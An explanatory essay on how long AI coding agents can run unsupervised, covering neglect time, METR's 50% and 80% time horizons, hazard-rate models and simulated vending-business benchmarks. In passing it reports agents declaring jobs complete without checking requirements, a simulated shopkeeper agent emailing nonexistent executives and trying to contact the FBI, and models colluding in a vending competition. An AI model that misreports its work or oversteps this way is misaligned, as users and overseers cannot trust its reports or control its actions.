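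Robots can have this problem too. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that moves quickly toward its target but is driving into a dead end, so its current effectiveness looks excellent until it has to turn back. An agent that writes a lot of code based on a wrong assumption is in a similar position, but its user has no equivalent of a map that would show the mistake.

One solution is to test the unfinished work at intervals. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tracks coding agents' scores over time and cost as they build a repository, the files that make up a software project. This shows whether an agent reaches a given score sooner or eventually reaches a higher one. The score normally rises over time because it measures how much of the work is done. To get something like a neglect curve, one would plot the slope, or progress per minute, and look for the point where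 it falls below an acceptable rate. Ordinary users could rarely do this, because they don't have ready-made tests for a program that does not exist yet.

Activity is much easier to measure, but less informative. Olsen and Wood could treat moving robots as effective because their simulated robots always got closer to the goal when they moved. AI agents can be active without making progress. In one run described in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a main agent started several sub-agents (other agents that it directs) and waited for their reports before writing any code itself. The run ended while the main agent was still planning, and the result passed 0 of 785 tests. Judged by activity, Olsen and Wood's standard, the run would have looked productive.

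Another possibility is to treat performance as all or nothing, as with the robot that drives until it hits a tree. At any moment, an agent's work is either still sound or already contains a mistake that will spoil the result. The neglect curve would then show the share of runs that are still sound after a given time, and an 80% threshold would give the time by which one run in five has gone wrong. To draw this curve, someone would have to find the fatal mistake in each failed run. The curve's shape depends on how failures are spread over a run, and researchers have proposed several models of this.

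### Questions, permissions and corrections

In the maze experiments the computer decided when a period of neglect ended. A software agent's run can stop for reasons that have little to do with its ability. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that users can allow every use of a tool, approve each use, or forbid the tool, and can choose differently for each tool. An agent that must ask before running any command may stop within a minute, but the same agent may continue for an hour if the user removes that requirement. The hour could include a mistake that the user would have caught when asked for approval, so a longer run doesn't necessarily mean a longer neglect time.

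A permission request that the user approves without thinking is much like a false alarm, since it takes up attention and changes nothing. When the agent asks a question because it needs the answer, any delay before the user replies counts as waiting time. A user who corrects the agent ends the period of neglect early, as Olsen and Wood's operators did when they saw a dead end ahead. We then can't know whether the agent would have noticed the problem itself.

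Developers often work in conditions similar to the secondary-task experiments. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), they can supervise agents between other tasks and interrupt at any time to guide them. But they choose when to look, rather than being locked out by a computer for a random period, and they probably look sooner when they expect trouble. Records of their behavior therefore can't be read as a neglect curve, as Crandall's data can.

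Interaction time also includes reviewing the agent's work, not just typing a reply. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, an article about running several coding agents in parallel, the software engineer Simon Willison says he was initially skeptical of the practice because AI-generated code needs review. His reading speed was the bottleneck, and he already found it hard to keep up with one model.

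Interaction time includes the time people spend on planning before the agent starts coding. In *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents*, Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at the communications company Infobip concentrates human effort on early research and planning, and delegates more as the plans mature. In their experience, early errors can compound in later phases, and correcting the finished code can make it bloated and fragile. Olsen and Goodrich made a similar point about a hypothetical robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run for a long time unaided, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the robot demands more attention overall.

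The formulas also assume that interaction restores the agent's performance. In an experiment in *The Observability Gap* (2026), people gave feedback to a coding agent that was building 3D scenes. They saw the images but not the code, and their feedback never led to a completely successful scene. The agent began to converge on a solution only when the researchers added a little information about the code. If an hour of feedback doesn't restore an agent's performance, the interaction time for that set-up is more than an hour and may have no upper limit.

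### When the task is finished

Olsen and Wood end a robot's activity time when it completes its command or gets stuck. Crandall and Cummings likewise end neglect time when the robot reaches its goal. This makes sense for supervising robots, because a robot that has finished or gotten stuck is idle and needs a new instruction. But it means the measured time can't be longer than the assignment. An agent that completes ten-minute jobs flawlessly would have a neglect time of ten minutes, even if it could work reliably for days.

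A statistician would instead treat each completed job, like the last stretch of the billing job, as a censored observation, which gives only a minimum for how long the agent could have run. Someone deciding whether to give the agent a longer job needs this approach. The other approach is right for planning an afternoon, because it shows when the agent will next be idle.

A faster robot can have a lower fan-out. When Olsen and Wood made their bouncing robot five times as fast, its average activity time fell by 70%, because it reached obstacles and goals sooner, and its fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. The same could happen with software. If an agent takes 60 minutes over a job and its user needs 20 minutes to review the result and assign another, the fan-out is 4. If a new version does the same work in 30 minutes, the fan-out drops to 2.5. The user still gets through three jobs an hour, since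 each one takes 20 minutes of their time, and the agent's time horizon hasn't changed. Olsen and Goodrich noted that one can increase a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, so a longer neglect time is not always an improvement.

Completion is also harder to recognize in software. The operator of the simulated robots could see on a map whether one had reached its goal. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* lists as one type of failure a main agent that declares the whole job complete without checking all the requirements. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* finds that coding agents tend to confirm that their program works rather than look for its flaws. A user who relies on the agent's report may therefore think a run succeeded when it had gone wrong much earlier.

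### One machine, many neglect times

Crandall and colleagues measured neglect time for an "interaction scheme" rather than for a robot alone. An interaction scheme combines a robot's autonomy with the interface through which a person controls it. Each measurement was for a particular task in surroundings of a particular complexity.

The interface alone can substantially change fan-out. Olsen and Wood kept the robots and the maze the same but lowered the screen resolution, so that people had to scroll around the maze. Their estimate of interaction effort rose by 25% to 46%, depending on the type of robot, and the planning robot's fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

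What people know about a machine also affects how long they ignore it. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, asked 60 people to play the video game Snake while a small robot crossed a map, and to press a button if the robot entered certain squares. They told half the participants that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. In the first two of three rounds, these participants concentrated more on their game than the others. By the third round, everyone had seen enough of the robot for the difference to disappear. The changes in trust showed up in how people played but not in their questionnaire answers.

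A neglect time of 40 minutes for a language model is therefore incomplete without the scaffold and its permissions, the kind of work, how the user follows the agent's progress, and the standard of work the user will accept. The same model might run for hours on code with good automatic tests if the user doesn't mind discarding one result in five. It might run for only a few minutes when it writes to customers and someone has to approve every message. A time horizon also depends on the scaffold, the tasks and the chosen success rate, but not on a supervisor or an interface.

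## What 50% and 80% success do and do not promise

Like a neglect time, a time horizon depends on a chosen threshold. METR's chart has a 50% version and an 80% version. For a job that matters, a user might prefer the horizon at 95% or 99%. METR doesn't publish either, but anyone can calculate them from the two horizons it does publish.

### Calculating a horizon for any success rate

METR's logistic curve predicts the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

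p = 1 / (1 + (t/h50)^β)

To find the task length for a chosen p, turn both sides upside down and subtract 1, which gives (t/h50)^β = (1 − p)/p. Then take logarithms and solve for t:

h_p = h50 · exp(−logit(p)/β)

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the logit is 0, so the formula returns h50. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 1.39. The logit rises to 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%.

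Two published horizons are enough to calculate the slope β. In 2025 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The first is 5.5 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 5.5 is 1.70, so β is 1.39/1.70, or about 0.8. With that slope, GPT-5's horizon would be about 4 minutes at 95% and half a minute at 99%. Each time the required odds of success quadruple, the horizon becomes 5.5 times shorter.

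Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR, which examined the statistical choices behind the horizons, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, the longest at the time. His figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes, so β is about 0.6 and the curve is flatter than GPT-5's. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

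| Chance of success | GPT-5 (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% | 25 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| 90%, calculated | 9 min | 18 min |
| 95%, calculated | 4 min | 5 min |
| 99%, calculated | 29 s | 19 s |

Opus 4.6's horizon is five times as long as GPT-5's at 50% success, but a third shorter at 99%. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because METR measured GPT-5 on its older set of tasks and has since corrected an error in its calculations. Even so, it is hard to believe that Opus 4.6 is less reliable than GPT-5 on tasks that take a person half a minute. More likely, the formula doesn't work this far from the middle of the curve.

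### Why the 95% and 99% figures mean little

All of a model's results determine the curve's two parameters, h50 and β, so a change in results at one end of the range of task lengths also moves the curve at the other end. The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. In his notes for METR, Thomas Kwa calls it "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". He points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall if the model improves on the long tasks that it completes only 20% of the time.

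Barry took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. This made the results strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

This happens because the curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fit penalizes each failure by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it, so a failure with a predicted chance of 1 in 1,000 counts ten times as much as one with an even chance. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR's tasks do little to correct this at the long-task end of the curve, because none takes longer than 30 hours.

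METR also flattened the curves by mistake until 3 March 2026, because its software penalized steep slopes. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Some allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, such as by capping the chance of success at 99.5%, and others don't assume a particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. For Opus 4.6, it gives horizons of roughly 8 hours and 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour and 35 minutes at 80%. It also raises the calculated 99% horizon from 19 seconds to about 2 minutes, from the same test results.

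If all models share one slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so each can be calculated from the other.

Errors in the human task times distort the two horizons in opposite directions. If METR has underestimated how long a hard task takes, a model that fails it appears to have failed a short task, which lowers the 80% horizon. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this raises the 50% horizons of the best models. Barry estimated the horizons without this noise by adding more noise and extrapolating backwards. For Opus 4.6, he used several curves, both on all the tasks and on METR's private tasks alone. The 50% horizon came out between about 5 and 8 hours, and the 80% horizon between 1 and 1.5 hours. He warns against relying on the exact numbers, but an 80% horizon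 of about an hour seems a fair summary of the evidence for that model.

In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise unevenly with task length and tested their curves on task families they had left out of the fit. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, including specific tests of the 50% and 80% horizons. Their curves did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12, but most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincided.

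Nguyen and Fithian's results are a reason to be more confident in the recent 50% horizons, but not in the calculated 95% ones. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, and the formula gives a 95% horizon of 4 minutes. Both lengths are between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which they found that difficulty changes little with task length. If 4-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally difficult, GPT-5 should succeed at them about equally often, so its real 95% horizon could be well below or well above 4 minutes.

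Kwa estimates that measuring performance directly at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than METR's whole current set. This agrees with a standard statistical rule. An agent that fails one task in 100 has only a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so a perfect score would be good evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. METR adds that many of these tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on.

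Measuring a 99% horizon would require far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If 2% had broken scoring programs or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Impossible tasks also complicate measurements on real work. Naam compared company figures with an estimate that the leading models' 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. He calculated that the 80% horizon was 133 times shorter on work inside OpenAI, or about 12 minutes, and 177 times shorter on work inside Google, or about 9 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of this work may have been impossible. An agent without access to the data a job requires will fail however capable it is. If a tenth of all jobs are like that, the agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are, it cannot reach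 80% and so has no 80% horizon.

### Half the tasks or half the attempts

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent has an even chance of completing each one, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. METR's curve doesn't show which is the case, because it predicts the average success rate over all tasks of a given length.

METR says that a 50% success rate reflects both differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task. It looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

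The difference matters to anyone who plans to let an agent try again. Suppose that GPT-5 has an even chance on each of the tasks where its results varied. It then succeeds on half of all the tasks at the first attempt, as it would if every task were a coin toss, but further attempts help much less:

| What "50%" means | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts | Chance that a second attempt works after one failure |
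|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin toss | 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Half always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5's thirds | 50% | 62.5% | 17% |

If GPT-5 can never do a third of the tasks, even unlimited attempts would complete only the other two-thirds. Each failure also makes it more likely that the task is one the agent can't do. After two failures, the next attempt has only a 10% chance of working. Automatically restarting failed jobs is therefore useful for the first retry or two, but an agent left overnight could spend the whole night retrying a job it can't do.

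Retrying also requires a way to recognize success. If a program can test the result, the scaffold can run the test and retry after a failure without human help. If there is no such test, someone has to work out which result is right after three attempts.

The all-or-nothing tasks are more encouraging for a user who gives an agent the same job repeatedly, such as a weekly data report. If the user's jobs split into thirds as GPT-5's tasks did, a job that has succeeded once has an 83% chance of succeeding again, rising to 94% after three successes in a row. If every job were a coin toss, the chance would stay at 50%. A user can try an agent on several recurring jobs, check the results carefully at first, and leave it alone with the ones that work. The agent's success rate on those jobs can be far above 50%, even if they are as long as its 50% horizon.

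The user has to predict which group a new job belongs to. Its length doesn't help, because the three groups in METR's breakdown have similar lengths, but the kind of work might. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to inference, which means running a finished model. Someone who knew only the 46% figure would underestimate the agents' success rate on the checks and overestimate it on the programming.

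"Every time" in METR's breakdown also covers only METR's own attempts, usually six to eight per task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass six out of six attempts more often than not. The third of tasks that GPT-5 always completed may therefore include many that it would fail once in ten or twenty attempts. Six successes in a row are good evidence that an agent can do a job, but little evidence that it is 99% reliable.

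### What success rate a run needs

The reliability a job requires depends on what a good result is worth and what happens to a bad one. Let V be the value of a successful result, C the cost of checking a result, and L the loss from an unnoticed failure. Assume for now that checking finds every failure, a failed result is worthless, and starting the agent costs almost nothing.

- If the user checks the result, the expected gain is pV − C, which is positive when p is above C/V.
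- If the user doesn't check it, the expected gain is pV − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is above L/(V + L).
- Checking is the better choice when C is less than (1 − p)L.

Two hypothetical jobs show how much checking time can vary. In one, an agent writes a script that converts a file from one format to another. The user can check the script in a few minutes by running it on some old files and comparing the results. In the other, an agent reads several hundred contracts and lists those with an unusual liability clause. To check that it hasn't missed any, someone has to read most of the contracts again.

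| | Conversion script | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success (V) | $200 | $400 |
| Cost of checking (C) | $10 | $360 |
| Loss from an unnoticed failure (L) | $300 | $20,000 |
| Success rate needed with a check | 5% | 90% |
| Success rate needed without a check | 60% | 98% |

If the script's output is checked, an agent with a 50% chance of success is well worth using, with an expected gain of $90 per run. The user could even try jobs longer than the agent's 50% horizon, since a 20% chance of success would still be worth $30 per run on average. Without a check, the user loses an average of $50 per run at a 50% chance of success.

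For the contracts, an agent with an 80% chance of success isn't worth using, because the user loses an average of $40 if its work is checked and $3,680 if it isn't. If the curve for Opus 4.6 were accurate at 98% success, the longest task the model could do reliably enough without a check would take a person about one minute.

An agent can run unattended whether or not someone checks its work afterward. A person who leaves an agent alone for five hours but checks its work before using it needs the lower of the two success rates, as long as the agent's actions can wait for the check. If the agent emails customers during the run, a check at the end comes too late, and the run needs the higher rate.

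A failed unattended run also wastes the user's time, because they come back expecting a result and have to start again. If that delay costs $100, the success rate needed for the checked script rises from 5% to 37%. Someone watching the run might have stopped it after ten minutes and lost much less.

Imperfect checks make a bigger difference. If the check misses one failure in ten, the success rate needed for the script rises from 5% to about 17%, still far below 50%. For the contracts, the rate needed rises from 90% to just over 98%, slightly higher than with no check, because the check costs nearly as much as the job is worth and still lets through failures that cost $20,000 each. METR's comparison of automatic and holistic scoring suggests that cheap checks often miss something.

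People who disagree about the value of a 50% horizon often have different jobs in mind. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% "a low bar" and says unreliability has been the key problem with generative AI. He wrote this after the release of Mythos Preview's results, when some observers worried that the model had become too capable for METR's chart to measure. Marcus replied that the tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% success, and harder still at 95%, though he noted that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

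A reader commenting on the article says most developers who use Claude Code run the agent, review the result and keep only the successes. For these developers, the reader writes, a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is "genuinely transformative". The reader calls 50% a disaster if the result goes directly to a customer, and says unsupervised commercial use needs a rate between 95% and 99.9%.

Kwa says that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. In these tasks, he says, reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. He writes that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate all tasks shorter than that.

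METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. But from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. Some of that difference probably comes from how METR fits the curve, since the shared-slope fit for Opus 4.6 gives almost the same ratio between the two horizons as GPT-5 had.

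Longer horizons can also make checking take more effort. Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can automate. Even if an agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to resolve. If the effort of checking grows faster than the value of the job, an agent needs a higher success rate to be worth using for longer work.

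## How performance decays over a long run

METR fits a logistic curve to an agent's results because the curve describes them well, but it has no theory of why agents would fail according to that formula. Ord (2025) suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent may have the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. This simple process could cause the decline, and it would give each agent a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon.

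### A constant chance of failure

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h50)

where h50 is the 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks. The minutes are still human task time. A hazard of 1% per minute means 1% for each minute of a skilled person's work, however quickly the agent does it.

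Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work just by doing it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance for Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting both right. The formula also implies that agents rarely repair their earlier mistakes, and that an agent is as likely to fail in the next minute after three hours without an error as it is when it has just started.

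If an agent's chance of failing per minute stays constant throughout a task, its horizon at success rate p is h50 · ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h50 is its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, but METR published a figure of 25 minutes.

Other models show the same discrepancy. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. His formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he considered within the margin of error. The formula fits Claude Opus 4.6 much worse. It predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, while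 METR's standard fit gives about 1 hour and 10 minutes, and reasonable alternative fits give at most roughly double that.

### A hazard that falls with task length

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had seen an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h50)^k)

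When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. The hazard falls with length if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6, and his estimate for people was 0.37. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have changed his mind because, as he notes, an extra parameter always improves the fit.

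The practical differences are largest for very short and very long tasks. This table compares three curves for GPT-5, all with the same 50% horizon. With k = 0.67, the Weibull curve also matches the published 80% horizon.

| Prediction for GPT-5 | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.67 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 99% horizon | 2 min | 14 s | 29 s |
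| Success on an 8-hour task | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Success on a 24-hour task | under 0.1% | 4% | 13% |

The data hardly distinguish the logistic curve from the Weibull. Ord reports that the logistic fitted slightly better in Hamilton's analysis. In Alexander Barry's comparison for METR, the two did similarly well. The curves nearly coincide in the middle of the range and separate at the ends, where there is little data. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He notes that its 99% horizon can be a twentieth of the logistic curve's, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

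If hazards fell during a run, an agent that had worked for three hours without a mistake would be safer to leave alone than one that had just started. Restarting a long job with a fresh agent would be a bad idea, because the new agent would begin at the highest hazard. If hazards rise during a run, both conclusions are reversed. It therefore matters whether hazards that fall with task length also fall over time within a run.

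### A mix of tasks can imitate a falling hazard

Each METR task has one length, and METR scores it only at the end. The curve therefore compares runs on short tasks with runs on different, longer tasks, and does not show how an agent's performance changes between the first hour of a job and the fourth.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, whatever their length. The agent has a constant hazard rate on each kind, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones.

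| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Constant hazard, starting from 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 6% |

The agent's hazard never changes on any task, but the averages make it seem to become more reliable as it works. It appears to fail 29% of the time in the first hour, but only about 10% of the time in each hour after the fourth. This happens because nearly all the successes among the longest tasks are on easy ones, so the average there reflects their lower hazard.

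Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it applies to METR's curves in general. If the slope β of a logistic horizon curve is 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. The slope is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is true of the published figures for both GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of mixed difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, lower than the values that had convinced Ord.

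A rising hazard can also produce the same curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. METR's tasks seem to differ this much, which would explain Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs at a task usually have the same outcome.

Zhao used this agreement between runs to try to separate the two effects. When two runs at the same task agree more often, differences between tasks explain more of the curve's shape and a falling hazard explains less. In METR's data, none of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. The basic analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer task set, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

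Even the basic result assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, an assumption METR's data can't test. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. The 24-step problems were the first halves of the 48-step problems.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 of these problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87.1% of runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 71.6% when they were the first half of a longer one. Zhao also tested gpt-oss-20b, another open model, on 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the first 48 was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer problems. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens.

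So a long task can be harder than a short one even in the part they share. This evidence comes from arithmetic chains, and Zhao says it is an open question whether the same is true of METR's agent tasks. Evaluators could find out fairly easily by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed points. Until they do, the shape of a horizon curve is not evidence about whether an agent gets better or worse as it runs.

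### Errors that lead to more errors

Researchers who study how performance changes within long runs mostly use artificial tasks, because they need to know whether each step is right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan and no outside knowledge, so any failure had to be an error in carrying out the steps.

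All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly after 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately by checking whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy also declined, so the models were making new errors increasingly often.

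To find out why performance decays, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, presumably because the text was so long. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further. They call this self-conditioning, and their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models did much better with long, correct histories, but their own errors still reduced their accuracy.

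Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this weakness. Qwen3 models with thinking on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, could not reliably add more than six numbers. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

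The leading models of 2026 think before they answer, so the worst of these results no longer describe the agents most people use. But thinking doesn't prevent all decay, as Zhao's experiments with two thinking models show. If each problem had a constant hazard, the chance of completing both halves would equal the square of the chance of completing the first. In all of Zhao's experiments it was lower on average, so the models made errors at a faster rate in the second half of at least some problems. The shortfall was large for Qwen3-8B and much smaller for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on problems twice as long.

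*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analyzed 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting each node to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in every run with two or four links, 67% of runs with eight, and 27% with sixteen. The other models were mostly small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so these success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

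Success fell as the number of steps grew, and in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fit that decline better than the alternatives Mittal tried. Within the long runs, however, accuracy per step averaged 58% in the first third and 44% in the last third. Comparing tasks therefore suggests a constant chance of failure per step, but following the runs suggests that accuracy declines as they go on.

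Mittal takes the decline as a sign that the hazard rises, but a simpler explanation may be that early errors carry forward. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. If later steps count as wrong because they build on an earlier error, accuracy will fall even if new errors are no more likely than before. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each update against the model's own previous total. Under either explanation, an unattended agent's later work is more likely to be wrong.

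### Running a simulated business

Running a business is more like the neglect-time experiments with robots than most software tasks are, because its performance can be measured every day. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. None of these jobs is difficult, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten hours of real time.

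The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing. On average, its sales stopped 82% of the way through a run, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's stopped after 44%. Every model had runs that went off course, and the agents rarely recovered. Causes included forgetting an order and misreading a delivery date.

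In its shortest run, Claude treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, and couldn't stock the machine. It also misremembered the conditions under which the business would fail. It wrote urgent emails to nonexistent executives and announced that the business was closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI. Another model, o3-mini, spent long periods just waiting for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers.

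The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, though they had a notepad and two other stores for older information. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when the visible history filled up and when a run went wrong, so running out of memory does not seem to explain the failures.

Current models do not usually collapse like this. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor benchmark, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its makers estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a competitive version reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 ended the year with the highest average balance, $11,182. The rivals undercut each other's prices, so that figure isn't directly comparable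 with the $63,000.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger business. An agent started with 40,000 yuan and ran 20 machines with a shared warehouse for 180 days. It had to pay for each visit to a machine and order stock several days ahead. Five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each did three runs. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. In the 2025 experiment, the two best models increased their net worth in only 7 of 10 runs.

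Even so, Shi and colleagues found that assets grew more slowly per day over days 136–165 than over days 16–45 in 13 of the 15 runs. This is close to a neglect curve, since nobody intervened and the measure is a rate of progress, but the seasons and the state of the inventory also changed over the six months and could also have affected growth. A simple program with fixed ordering and pricing rules ended with about 211,000 yuan, more than every model except GPT-6.1 Sol, which averaged 309,000.

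The runs suggest how an agent can stay in business while its performance gets worse. One model, Kimi K3, ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of them weren't selling. It already had 2,158 units of one such product in the warehouse before the last order, which added another 80. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned more gross profit late in the simulation than early on, but higher warehouse and visiting costs offset most of the gain.

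### Stopping, stalling and carrying on

These failures would have different consequences for an absent user. Suppose an agent hits a problem 40 minutes into a job and the user comes back after two hours.

| After minute 40 the agent | The user finds | The extra 80 minutes cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, and reports the problem | 40 minutes of sound work and a question | A delay |
| Stalls, for example by repeating a command that fails | 40 minutes of sound work and a long log | A delay and the price of the tokens |
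| Carries on from a wrong assumption | What looks like two hours of work | A delay, the tokens, and the time to find the mistake and undo what follows from it |

An agent that stops has a neglect curve like that of the robot that drives until it reaches a tree. Its progress and activity both fall to zero, so the scaffold can alert the user. An agent that stalls also stops making progress, but it remains active. A user can still detect the stall by checking whether the work is changing, for example through new files or newly passing tests. In both cases the earlier good work is safe, and staying away longer only adds to the delay.

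When an agent carries on from an error, it may appear to progress as fast as before. Its true progress can be negative, like that of a maze robot driving away from its goal, because each new piece of work adds to what someone has to undo. A neglect time based on activity would therefore greatly overestimate how long the user can leave this agent alone.

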